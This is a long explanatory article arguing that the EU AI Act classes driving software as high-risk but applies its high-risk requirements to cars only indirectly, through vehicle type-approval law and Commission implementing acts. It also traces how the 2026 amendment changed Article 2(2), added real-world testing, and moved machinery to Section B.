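# The misconception that the EU AI Act directly regulates self-driving cars

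## The claim, and how the EU approved cars before the AI Act

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and attaches a long list of duties to those it classes as "high-risk". Because a failure in a self-driving car's software can kill, people often conclude that these cars are high-risk AI and that their makers must meet the Act's high-risk duties.

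The claim is right about the classification but wrong that the high-risk requirements apply directly. Motor vehicles fall under the product laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by those laws, and the high-risk requirements are not among them. Those requirements are supposed to reach cars indirectly, through technical rules that the European Commission, the EU's executive, writes under the EU's older vehicle approval law. The Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes those rules. The manufacturer therefore answers to a vehicle approval authority under vehicle law for the system that drives the car.

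### What the AI Act asks of a high-risk system

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring. Next come high-risk systems, followed by systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, whose providers mainly have to be transparent with people. All other AI systems, which the Commission says are the majority, face no additional obligations.

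A system can become high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk, with some exceptions, if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Cars fall under Article 6(1), which relies on product law and sets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I (or be such a product itself), and the product must need a third party's assessment before it goes on sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the current definition of a safety component, which includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. Software that steers and brakes clearly qualifies, and a car does need outside approval before sale. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, also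 concluded in a December 2025 note for the car industry that such AI is high-risk, but that only certain provisions of the Act apply to it directly.

An entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including road traffic, and the Commission's page gives transport as an example. The entry concerns managing and operating traffic rather than driving a vehicle, though it could be misread as covering self-driving cars. Squire Patton Boggs sees a possible overlap only in edge cases, such as when a car's AI interacts so closely with a "smart road" that it becomes a safety component of traffic management.

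The high-risk requirements themselves are in Articles 8 to 15:

- **Article 8:** the system must meet the requirements below, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art.
- **Article 9:** a risk management process must run throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10:** training and test data must be relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible.
- **Article 11:** technical documentation must exist before the system goes on the market.
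- **Article 12:** the system must be able to log events automatically.
- **Article 13:** the system must come with instructions that let its deployers understand and properly use its output.
- **Article 14:** people must be able to oversee the system in use, and to override or stop it.
- **Article 15:** the system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack to an appropriate degree.

Where these articles apply directly, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must have a quality management system, take the AI through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. If the claim were true, carmakers would have to do all of this. Even the products that are covered do not have to comply yet. The *Article 6* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk systems under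 Annex I.

Some of the Act's requirements would fit a car badly. Article 13 is written for "deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity, as most people driving their own car would be. Article 14 requires human oversight while the system is in use, but a fully automated vehicle is meant to run without a driver supervising it. These problems can probably be solved, for example by having a remote operator oversee the vehicle, but someone has to adapt the requirements to vehicles. Vehicle law already had a procedure that could incorporate the adapted requirements.

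### How a car gets its approval

That procedure is type-approval, in which a national authority certifies that a vehicle type (a group of vehicles that share certain basic features) meets EU requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the Type-Approval Regulation, sets out the rules.

The manufacturer first chooses one member state's approval authority and sends it an application with a folder of data, drawings, photographs and anything else the authority asks for. It may file only one application per type and must declare that no other authority has already refused the car. This stops a manufacturer that fails in one country from submitting the same car in another.

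A technical service, a testing body designated by the authority, then tests vehicles representative of the type. Where the rules give a range of values for a test, the testers may pick any value within it, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test. Computer simulation can replace some physical tests if the manufacturer requests it and the authority agrees. Article 25(4), the provision that matters most for automated driving, gives the authority and the testers access to the vehicle's software and algorithms, as far as they consider it necessary for their work. They can also demand documents that explain how the manufacturer developed a system and what its software does. The regulation included all of these provisions from the start, in 2018.

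The authority issues the approval if the type meets the requirements and the manufacturer's production arrangements are in order. It must refuse if it finds that the vehicle presents a serious safety risk, even if the type meets every requirement. An approval is valid across the EU, so other member states may not block the sale or registration of vehicles that comply, except under the special procedures for dangerous or non-compliant ones. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, certifying that the car matches the approved type. Nobody can sell or register the car without a valid certificate.

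Checks continue after approval. The approval authority tests samples from production at least once every three years, unless more specific rules set another interval. Market surveillance authorities, which must work independently of the approval authorities, test vehicles already on the market. Each country must run at least one such test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. Market surveillance authorities too can demand access to software and algorithms. The Commission also runs its own tests, but may not assign them to the technical service that did the original ones. A manufacturer that changes anything recorded in the approval file must tell the approval authority, which decides whether the change requires new tests or a new approval.

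When a manufacturer builds a vehicle with new technology that the existing rules cannot accommodate, Article 39 allows an exemption if the manufacturer shows, with test results, that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets those rules. The Commission has to authorise the exemption. While it decides, the national authority can grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country, though other countries may accept it. Once the Commission has authorised an exemption, it must start adapting the rules to the technology.

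### What EU law contained on automated cars in 2019

The Type-Approval Regulation mostly sets out procedure and refers to a list of other acts for the technical requirements. Much of the safety content is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the General Safety Regulation. Its subjects include crash protection, brakes, tyres, emergency braking, lane-keeping, drowsiness warnings and protection against cyberattacks. It also covers self-driving cars, which it divides into two classes.

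Article 3(21) defines an "automated vehicle" as a motor vehicle built to move autonomously "for certain periods of time without continuous driver supervision", but with a driver still expected or required to intervene. Article 3(22) defines a "fully automated vehicle" as one built to move autonomously without any driver supervision.

Article 11(1) then names six subjects on which these vehicles have to meet technical specifications:

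- systems that replace the driver's control of the vehicle, including signalling, steering, accelerating and braking;
- systems that give the vehicle real-time information about its own state and its surroundings;
- systems that monitor whether the driver is available to take over (not for fully automated vehicles);
- event data recorders, which store data from around the time of a crash;
- a common format for exchanging data, for instance so that vehicles of different brands can drive in convoy;
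- systems that give safety information to other road users.

The European Parliament and the Council adopted this law on 27 November 2019. The Commission's power to write the specifications began on 5 January 2020, and the whole regulation has applied since 6 July 2022. The AI Act proposal, which europeansources.info lists as COM(2021)206, came after EU law had defined self-driving cars and decided which officials would write the rules for them.

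In 2019 Article 11 only named six subjects and left the specifications to the Commission. It described functions and didn't mention artificial intelligence, so it covers a perception system whether engineers wrote the rules by hand or trained a neural network. Some of the six subjects overlap with requirements later set by the AI Act. Crash recorders serve part of the purpose of the logs required by Article 12 of that Act, and driver monitoring bears on human oversight, which Article 14 covers. But none of the six corresponds to Article 10, on the quality of training data, which is a real gap for a car that learned to drive from examples.

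### Why the detail sits in Commission acts

The Commission fills in vehicle law through two kinds of act, and the difference between them lies mostly in who can stop it.

A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. Under the General Safety Regulation, the Commission consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council. Either can block the act by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by another two months. For example, the Commission uses delegated acts to update the lists of requirements and to set test procedures for driver drowsiness warnings.

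An implementing act sets uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Under this regulation, a committee of member state representatives, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, checks the Commission's drafts. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission may not adopt the draft. The regulation gives Parliament no two-month period to object in this procedure. The specifications for automated vehicles under Article 11 are set by implementing acts, so they depend on the Commission and the member states' representatives.

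The General Safety Regulation cites technical progress as the reason for its delegated powers, and its amendment history supports this. Nine acts amended it between 2021 and 2025, of which eight were Commission delegated regulations and the other was the AI Act. Many of the requirements come from UN Regulations on vehicles, which countries revise in numbered series. A delegated act is enough to bring a new series into EU law, and putting each one through Parliament and Council would take far longer. The design of type-approval is another reason to delegate. One authority's approval binds every other member state, so all of them need to apply the same tests with the same limits, and legislators rarely want to negotiate that much detail.

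Many other EU product laws instead state general essential requirements and leave the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and companies may choose whether to follow. If a company follows them, its product is presumed to comply. The AI Act is one of these laws. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and the European Commission describes the Act's requirements as result-oriented, with the concrete technical solutions left to standards and codes of practice. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. Recital 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists that delay among the reasons why complying with the Act had proved more burdensome than expected.

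The contrast is not absolute, because Article 4(4) of the General Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to design vehicles to minimise the risk of injury, which is about as general as an essential requirement can be. But an approval authority works mainly from specifications and test procedures. If the AI Act applied directly and a carmaker built its driving software to a harmonised standard for Article 15, the software would be presumed to comply with that article. The car would still need a type-approval, which the authority grants on the basis of the acts listed in vehicle law.

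## 2021 to 2024: how lawmakers kept vehicles outside direct application

The Commission's original proposal of 21 April 2021, COM(2021) 206, already excluded cars from direct application. Its explanatory memorandum divides EU product law into two groups. For products under the "New Legislative Framework", such as machinery, toys and medical devices, the existing product checks would also cover the new AI requirements. The proposal would not apply directly to products under "Old Approach" laws, for which the memorandum gives aviation and cars as examples. Instead, the Commission would have to take the high-risk requirements into account when it later adopted delegated or implementing acts under those laws.

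In Brussels jargon, "Old Approach" laws set detailed specifications, while the newer model sets general essential requirements. *Internal Market 3.0* (De Vries, Kanevskaia and de Jager, 2023) examines the draft AI Act against the history of the newer model. Lift and toy makers already work with essential requirements and CE marking, so the AI requirements could be added to their existing procedures, but type-approval has no such procedure.

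Article 2(2) of the proposal listed eight acts, including the Type-Approval Regulation and the General Safety Regulation. Only Article 84 of the AI Act would apply to high-risk AI systems that were products under those acts or safety components of such products. Article 84 required the Commission to review the AI Act periodically and placed no obligations on manufacturers. Articles 75 to 82 amended the eight acts so that the AI Act's requirements would apply to these systems indirectly.

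*Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, Lölfing's analysis for the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the carmakers' association ACEA called for a "sectoral" and light-touch approach to AI long before the proposal came out, and that the Commission followed such calls. Lobbying by carmakers can't fully explain the Commission's approach, though, because the eight acts also cover tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment, trains, aircraft and airport security, and the Commission treated them all in much the same way.

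The European Parliament's transport committee (TRAN, 2022) gave a different reason in a draft opinion. Each mode of transport already had its own safety rules, and the committee worried that a general law might fall short of what a particular mode needed. It therefore wanted sectoral law to prevail in some instances, and believed that the Commission had intended this. Industry worried instead that general rules would be too heavy, but both concerns led to the same drafting. When Lölfing wrote, neither Parliament nor the Council had tried to bring cars back under the Act's direct application.

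### The adopted text, link by link

Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to its EUR-Lex record. By then lawmakers had renumbered the articles and expanded Article 2(2), but the Act still did not apply directly to cars. This exclusion follows from four provisions read together.

Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it has a safety role in an Annex I product and a third-party assessment is required before sale. This applies even if the AI is sold separately from the product, so a company that supplies perception software to carmakers can't avoid the classification that way. Holistic AI's *Driving Innovation*, a March 2024 article by a company that sells AI governance tools, applies both conditions to cars. Its example of a safety component is an AI system that manages emergency brakes, and it identifies the technical services that test vehicles as the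 third party.

Lölfing complained that the proposal defined a safety component too broadly. An average car has more than 30,000 parts, and the definition could cover AI that monitors tyre pressure or oil temperature, or arguably even face recognition that unlocks the doors. But the classification creates no duty for the carmaker. A broad definition mainly increases the number of vehicle systems for which the Commission must consider the AI requirements.

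Annex I determines the consequences of the classification. In the 2024 text, Section A lists twelve New Legislative Framework laws, including those on lifts, toys and medical devices. Section B lists the eight transport acts from the 2021 proposal, including the Type-Approval Regulation (point 18) and the General Safety Regulation (point 19).

**Article 2(2)** then cuts the Act down for Section B. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* prints the 2024 wording next to the later one. For AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and related to Section B products, only these provisions applied:

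- Article 6(1), the classification itself;
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend the eight transport acts;
- Article 112, under which the Commission evaluates and reviews the AI Act;
- Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for developing and testing AI), but only in so far as the transport acts have integrated the high-risk requirements.

None of these requires a carmaker to build or document anything in a particular way. The main additions since 2021 are an express reference to Article 6(1), which confirms that the AI in question is high-risk, and conditional access to sandboxes.

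The limit in Article 2(2) covers a class of AI systems, not everything inside a vehicle. Holistic AI points out that if vehicle law doesn't cover an AI system in a car, the system must still be checked for whether its use is listed in Annex III and whether it triggers transparency duties. A voice assistant that chats with passengers is the obvious candidate.

Lawmakers gave their reason for this approach in Recital 49. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers amended the eight acts so that the Commission would take the high-risk requirements into account in light of each sector's technical and regulatory features, "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms and authorities". They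 wanted to bring the content of the AI requirements into vehicle law without adding a separate enforcement system.

### The two articles that amend car law

Article 107 of the AI Act adds Article 5(4) to the Type-Approval Regulation. The new paragraph provides that when the Commission adopts delegated acts under Article 5(3) concerning AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account" (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter XIII*, a law firm's copy of the Act's final provisions).

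In Article 5(3), the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission a narrow power to add and update references in Annex II, the regulation's list of the acts that contain the technical requirements. The delegated acts therefore determine which rules a vehicle has to meet, but they usually don't contain those rules.

Article 109 matters more. It adds Article 11(3) to the General Safety Regulation. In the consolidated text (the version with all amendments included) by the European Parliament and Council, this provision is nearly the same sentence, but it concerns the implementing acts under Article 11(2), which contain the technical specifications for automated and fully automated vehicles. If a rule on training data or human oversight ever binds the maker of a self-driving car through this route, it will most likely be in one of these acts.

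Automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, illustrates the different roles of implementing and delegated acts. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added an annex of technical specifications for these systems, including safety performance and tests in selected scenarios. Twenty days later, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* added an "Automated Valet Parking" row to the table in Annex II, with a reference to the General Safety Regulation. The technical requirements are in the implementing act, and it's hard to see how an official could apply the AI Act's article on data quality, for example, when adding a row to a table.

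Article 109 amends only Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, which covers automated vehicles. The AI Act did not change the regulation's separate powers for emergency braking and lane-keeping in ordinary cars (Article 7) or for drowsiness warnings and speed assistance (Article 6). So the AI-controlled emergency brake in Holistic AI's example can be high-risk, but the Commission has no express duty to consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes the detailed braking rules for a car with a human driver. The only link between those rules and the AI Act is the weaker one through Article 107.

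The wording is also ambiguous. Both paragraphs cover acts "concerning" AI systems that are safety components, but the specifications for automated vehicles describe functions, whatever technology performs them. The Commission could argue that a technology-neutral act doesn't concern AI systems. That would be a poor reading, since Article 11(3) would then apply to almost nothing, but more explicit wording would have prevented the argument.

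Both articles refer only to Chapter III, Section 2, which contains Articles 8 to 15. They leave out most of what makes the AI Act a burden for companies:

- the provider's duties in Section 3, including the quality management system (Article 17);
- the duties of deployers (Article 26), such as assigning trained people to oversee the system;
- the Act's own conformity assessment, declaration of conformity and CE marking;
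- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73);
- the Act's fines (Article 99).

Articles 107 and 109 also omit registration in the EU's database of high-risk systems, but this makes no difference to cars. Article 49 requires registration only for the uses listed in Annex III, so a system that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to would not need registering anyway. Articles 107 and 109 don't require the Commission to put comparable duties in vehicle law, but it may still do so under its existing powers.

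### The same component in a lift and in a robotaxi

A lift installer and the maker of a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, could both use a camera with a neural network that checks whether anyone is standing in a doorway. If the system fails, a door could close on a person, or the cabin could move off while someone is halfway in. The camera system is a safety component in both products, and both need a third party's assessment before sale, so it is high-risk in both under Article 6(1). The Act then treats the two cases differently, because lifts are in Section A and cars are not. The table shows the position under the Act as adopted in 2024, if the installer and the carmaker sell the camera system under their own names as part of their products.

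| | Lift (Section A) | Robotaxi (Section B) |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the component | The lift installer, as provider of the AI system | The vehicle manufacturer |
| What that company must do | Meet Articles 8 to 15 and the provider duties of the AI Act, as well as lift law | Meet the specifications in vehicle law and obtain type-approval |
| Who checks before sale | A notified body (an independent assessor that a member state has designated) under lift law | The approval authority and its technical service |
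| Who checks afterwards | The market surveillance authority for lifts | The approval authority, the market surveillance authority for vehicles, and the Commission |
| What the AI Act asks of the operator | The deployer duties of Article 26 | Nothing for this component |
| Fines | Up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower), plus penalties under lift law | National penalties, or Commission fines of up to EUR 30,000 per vehicle |

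The lift installer has to follow two laws at once. Recital 64 of the AI Act calls for "simultaneous and complementary application", because product laws such as those on machinery and medical devices don't cover risks specific to AI. A 2026 text from the Council of the EU describes the Act as applying "in conjunction with" the laws in Section A. To limit duplication, the Act has the notified body check the AI requirements as part of the lift's assessment, and it lets the installer combine the paperwork. But the installer still has to show, for example, that the training images adequately represent the people who will use the lift, including wheelchair users and small children.

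The robotaxi maker has to show this only if a vehicle specification requires it. The camera plausibly counts as a system that informs the vehicle about its own state and surroundings. Such systems are one of the six subjects in Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, so the Commission can regulate them in detail. The robotaxi maker remains responsible even if it buys the camera from a supplier, because the Type-Approval Regulation defines the manufacturer as the person responsible for all aspects of the approval, whether or not that person takes part in every stage of design and construction.

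Penalties for cars are not necessarily milder than those in the AI Act. Under Article 84 of the Type-Approval Regulation, member states set the penalties for companies that break the rules. A European Parliament summary mentions falsified test results, false declarations and incorrect data as grounds. The Commission can also fine manufacturers and importers up to EUR 30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, though not on top of a national penalty for the same infringement. At that rate, the maximum fine would be EUR 15 million for 500 robotaxis, equal to the fixed amount in the AI Act, and EUR 3 billion for 100,000 cars. Authorities can also order corrective measures, and the owners don't pay for the repairs.

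The bigger difference is what counts as an infringement. A lift installer that trained the camera on poor data breaks Article 10 of the AI Act even if nobody has been hurt. A robotaxi maker that did the same breaks vehicle law only if the camera fails a vehicle requirement or the Commission has written a requirement about the data.

### What "taken into account" requires

Articles 107 and 109 don't say who must take the requirements into account, whereas the parallel article on marine equipment, Article 105, names the Commission, as Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act shows. The difference probably doesn't matter, because only the Commission adopts the acts in question and Recital 49 names it for all eight laws. A carmaker therefore cannot breach Article 11(3), and an approval authority cannot refuse a car because the manufacturer ignored Article 10 of the AI Act.

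Article 11 also sets no deadline for the duty, although elsewhere the General Safety Regulation requires the Commission to publish certain acts at least 15 months before the requirements start to apply. The duty arises "when adopting" an act, so it doesn't oblige the Commission to adopt one, or to reopen specifications that it wrote before the duty existed.

It is harder to say how far the Commission may depart from the requirements. Lölfing writes that it "must" take them into account and expects binding acts to extend them to cars, but also wants the Commission to adapt them considerably, which assumes that it has the discretion to do so. Lölfing argues that the standard for representative training data should allow some shortfall if automated cars bring large enough benefits, for instance to the environment. Because the human oversight requirement fits self-driving cars badly, Lölfing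 proposes that the car keep its passengers informed of its status and of when and how to intervene. Lölfing also asks whether risk management should require a carmaker to consider effects as remote as the loss of driving jobs.

Holistic AI reads the clause more loosely, as an instruction to "consider" the requirements. It calls the Act a bridge between the two sets of rules. In 2024, it thought it was unclear whether carmakers' future duties would fully match the Act's.

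The text supports the view that the Commission may adapt the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Under Recital 49, it is to proceed from the specific features of each sector, which would be pointless if it had to copy those articles unchanged. Article 2(2) makes the sandboxes available only "in so far as" the requirements "have been integrated" into the transport acts, so lawmakers evidently allowed for partial or late integration. Where they wanted strict compliance, they wrote it into the law, as in Article 11(1) of the General Safety Regulation, under which automated vehicles "shall comply" with the specifications.

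The clause still has legal force, because "shall" is binding and the EU treaties require the Commission to state reasons for its legal acts. On the most defensible reading, the Commission must examine each requirement, may adapt one for vehicles, and may perhaps leave one out if it can explain why it doesn't fit. If the Commission ignored the requirements, member states' representatives could vote down a draft implementing act in committee, and a member state or Parliament could ask the Court of Justice to annul the finished act.

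The valet parking acts of March 2026 are weak evidence of how the Commission will behave. Their recitals attribute the need for new rules to technological and regulatory developments and don't mention the AI Act. But the Commission adopted both acts before Article 11(3) appeared in the consolidated General Safety Regulation of 2 August 2026, so the omission doesn't show that it ignored a duty that already applied.

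## 2024 to 2026: how the claim spread and what the 2026 amendment changed

Soon after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, Freeman, a Bird & Bird lawyer who had founded Tesla's European legal department, set out twelve compliance steps for makers of automated vehicles and their software suppliers in *How to prepare for the European Artificial Intelligence Act*. Freeman told them to prepare for "stringent obligations" and warned of recalls, market bans and fines of up to EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In one paragraph, Freeman concedes that the Act has a "limited direct scope of application to the automotive sector" and mentions the Commission's duty to take the Act's requirements into account, but disregards this in the twelve steps and presents the duties as the manufacturer's own.

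Freeman tells manufacturers to prepare for the Act's conformity assessments, monitor their vehicles after sale and report incidents. These steps would not bind carmakers even if the Commission copied every requirement it has to consider, because Articles 107 and 109, which amend car law, refer only to the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The EUR 35 million fine is for banned practices such as social scoring, not for bad driving software. Bird & Bird had already published a correct account in 2023, in which Lölfing wrote that the Act would affect automated vehicles only indirectly.

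After the 2026 amendment, the claim began to include a start date for the obligations. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and ERTICO, a public-private partnership for intelligent transport, then summarised it for its partners. The summary listed 2 August 2028 as the start of high-risk obligations for AI in Annex I products, "e.g. vehicle safety components". *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, a page by Modulos, which sells software for managing such duties, gave the same date in December 2026 for "AI safety components in type-approved vehicles". It also said that the software a car uses to perceive, plan and steer triggers the full regime of conformity assessment, documentation, monitoring and incident reporting.

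Modulos also says that these duties arrive through type-approval, "with no parallel filing". It is right about the route, but no provision brings the duties into type-approval on 2 August 2028, and several of them are not among the requirements the Commission has to consider.

The trade press has made a similar slip. *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Bracy's May 2026 report for the privacy association IAPP, lists connected cars with medical devices and toys as sectors where the Commission would resolve overlaps with the Act. The mechanism for doing so covers only products under Section A, so it doesn't apply to cars.

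### Why the error is easy to make

Driving software is classified as high-risk AI under Article 6(1). For most products, that classification brings high-risk duties, but this depends on which section of Annex I lists the relevant law, a detail that summaries often omit. A timeline by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026 and based partly on European Commission data, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products covered by Annex I, without naming a section. A post by the law firm Cooley does the same in a table of deadlines that includes machinery as an example. The post later explains that the amendment moved machinery to Section B, so most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply to it directly.

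The Act's own wording makes the mistake more likely. Because of the exclusion in Article 2(2), the only part of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III that starts to apply to cars on 2 August 2028 is Article 6(1), which classifies systems as high-risk. But the amended Article 113, at the other end of the Act, sets that date for all three sections for systems that are high-risk under "Article 6(1) and Annex I". Anyone who reads only Article 113 will conclude that carmakers have until then to comply.

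The European Parliament and Council made the opposite mistake in Recital 20 of the 2026 amendment, which describes Article 6(1) as if it covered only components of Section A products. That would mean driving software isn't high-risk at all. The articles don't support this reading, because Article 6(1) refers to all of Annex I and Article 2(2) expressly deals with high-risk systems in Section B products.

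### How machinery alone came to move

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, partly to postpone high-risk duties for which the standards weren't ready. Its proposal left the two lists in Annex I, Sections A and B, unchanged. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a set of amendments adopted on 26 March, would instead have deleted Section A and moved all of its laws into Section B. Parliament argued that applying the AI Act and a product law side by side could create overlaps and costs without improving protection.

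Parliament wanted to keep the AI requirements for these products. Its amendments would have added a clause to each product law stating that the relevant requirements in Articles 8 to 15 "shall be deemed to constitute" essential requirements of that law. A lift installer would still have had to meet them, but under lift law. Carmakers would have been in the same Section B, but under the looser "taken into account" clause of 2024, which Parliament did not propose to change.

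The presidency of the Council of the European Union, then held by Cyprus, reported in a note of 17 April, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), that member states did not support so radical a change. It warned that the change would leave the sectors concerned "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. Cars had been in that position since 2024, so the note is good evidence of how the presidency understood Section B.

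The presidency offered Parliament other ways to reduce overlap, including a narrower definition of "safety component" and a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where a product law already has similar requirements. It also asked the governments how much further they would go. The last of its four options was to move some of the laws, such as the Machinery Regulation.

The next round of talks began on 28 April and broke down after twelve hours. In *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, Bracy identifies the move from Section A to Section B as the obstacle. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed lighter rules for industrial AI, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". But Parliament was divided. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who negotiated on AI, warned that a complete shift would break the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Without a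 deal, the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026.

The negotiators settled on 7 May, after another nine hours of talks. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, moving the machinery law was a key demand from Germany. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, denied that it was a concession to Germany alone and complained that Parliament had wanted to move twelve laws but the Council had accepted only one. Bracy reports that the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery but regretted that medical device makers would still face overlapping duties. The consumer organisation BEUC objected that the deal took critical AI systems out of the rules.

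Section A now lists eleven laws and Section B nine. The Commission's proposal, Parliament's amendments and the Council presidency's four options all left cars in Section B. The dispute was over which other products should be added to that section.

### The new Article 2(2) and real-world testing

The amendment replaced Article 2(2), the provision that keeps the high-risk requirements from applying directly to cars. For high-risk systems related to Section B products, only these provisions now apply:

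- Article 6(1), the classification;
- Article 60a, a new article on testing in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend other EU laws and contain transitional and review provisions.

Articles 57, 58 and 59, on regulatory sandboxes, apply only to the extent that the sectoral laws have integrated the high-risk requirements. In 2024, this conditional provision listed only Article 57.

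Two of the other additions, Articles 110 and 111, change little for carmakers. Article 110 brings the AI Act under the EU directive on collective actions by consumers. Article 111 deals with systems already on the market, and requires providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply with the Act by 2 August 2030. Even if this covers a city's driverless buses, it can hardly require their providers to comply with articles that Article 2(2) has excluded.

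In Recital 27 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council describe Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the AI Act. This clearly answers the claim about self-driving cars, but "for most purposes" matters because Article 60a does apply to vehicles directly.

Under Article 60a, member states may allow companies to test high-risk AI in Section B products in real-world conditions, outside a sandbox, to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. The Commission had proposed arranging these tests through voluntary agreements between itself and the member states. In the final version, a state that wants to allow them adopts a framework, alone or with other states, and notifies the Commission before implementing it. The authorities involved must also remove practical obstacles, for instance to using public infrastructure.

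Each framework must require the company to agree on a testing plan with the competent authority, which for a car can be the authority responsible under vehicle law. The framework must also include most of Article 60's conditions for testing other high-risk systems, including informed consent from test subjects, a six-month limit that can be extended once, and the reporting of serious incidents. Lawmakers left out the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, probably because a turn cannot be undone once the car has made it.

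Consent will be awkward to handle on a public road. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a test subject as a person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions". A passenger clearly participates, but it's less clear whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car does.

The relationship between Article 60a and vehicle law is also unclear. The tests must comply with vehicle law, but its requirements do not restrict Article 60a where that is necessary to make the testing possible. A member state could read this as permission to set aside any vehicle rule that obstructs testing, while a cautious approval authority would probably read it more narrowly. It is also unclear whether Article 76, on the supervision of tests, applies. The amendment adapts it to cover Article 60a, but Article 2(2) does not list it among the provisions that apply.

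Article 60a has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. It is optional for member states, and no manufacturer has to run such a test. A manufacturer that does checks its car against requirements that don't yet bind the manufacturer. Recital 27 explains that vehicle law is supposed to contain corresponding requirements eventually, and that testing lets companies and authorities find out beforehand how well a car meets them.

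### A clearer definition of "safety component"

The 2024 definition of "safety component" depended partly on whether a component fulfils a "safety function", but it did not explain that term. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.

A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless of Article 6(1a). A carmaker therefore cannot rely on the exclusion for a system that drives on the motorway by calling it automation for the driver's convenience.

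Software that steers and brakes therefore remains a safety component. An AI system that only picks the most economical route or adjusts the seats should fall outside the definition. A tyre-pressure monitor is probably still covered, since part of its purpose is to prevent accidents. Parliament had wanted the definition also to require that the AI be necessary for the product to comply with EU safety requirements, but the final text does not include this condition.

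ERTICO welcomes the change as clearer guidance for developers of automated driving systems. The change affects them less in practice than that suggests, because the classification alone gives a carmaker no new duties.

### The dates for cars and the deadline for machinery

Articles 102 to 110 of the AI Act have applied since 27 July 2026, only six days earlier than they would have without the amendment. They include the two articles that amend car law, which require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts the relevant acts. Article 6(1) will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the 2024 text provided.

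The Commission's duty can apply before driving software formally becomes high-risk on 2 August 2028. The clauses in car law refer to AI systems that are "safety components", a term defined in Article 3, which already applies, and they don't mention Article 6(1). The Commission could therefore set data-quality rules for the software in 2027. If it did nothing, the software would become high-risk without any new duty for its manufacturer.

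Machinery is now in Section B too, but Parliament and the Council gave the Commission far stricter instructions for it.

| | Machinery | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Take the AI requirements into account when it adopts relevant acts |
| Parts of the AI Act concerned | Articles 8 to 15, and Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (incident reporting) | Articles 8 to 15 |
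| Result required | The new rules must reflect the relevant requirements and give protection consistent with the AI Act | None specified |
| Deadline | The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 | None |
| Before the sector has its own AI standards | Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act | No equivalent provision |

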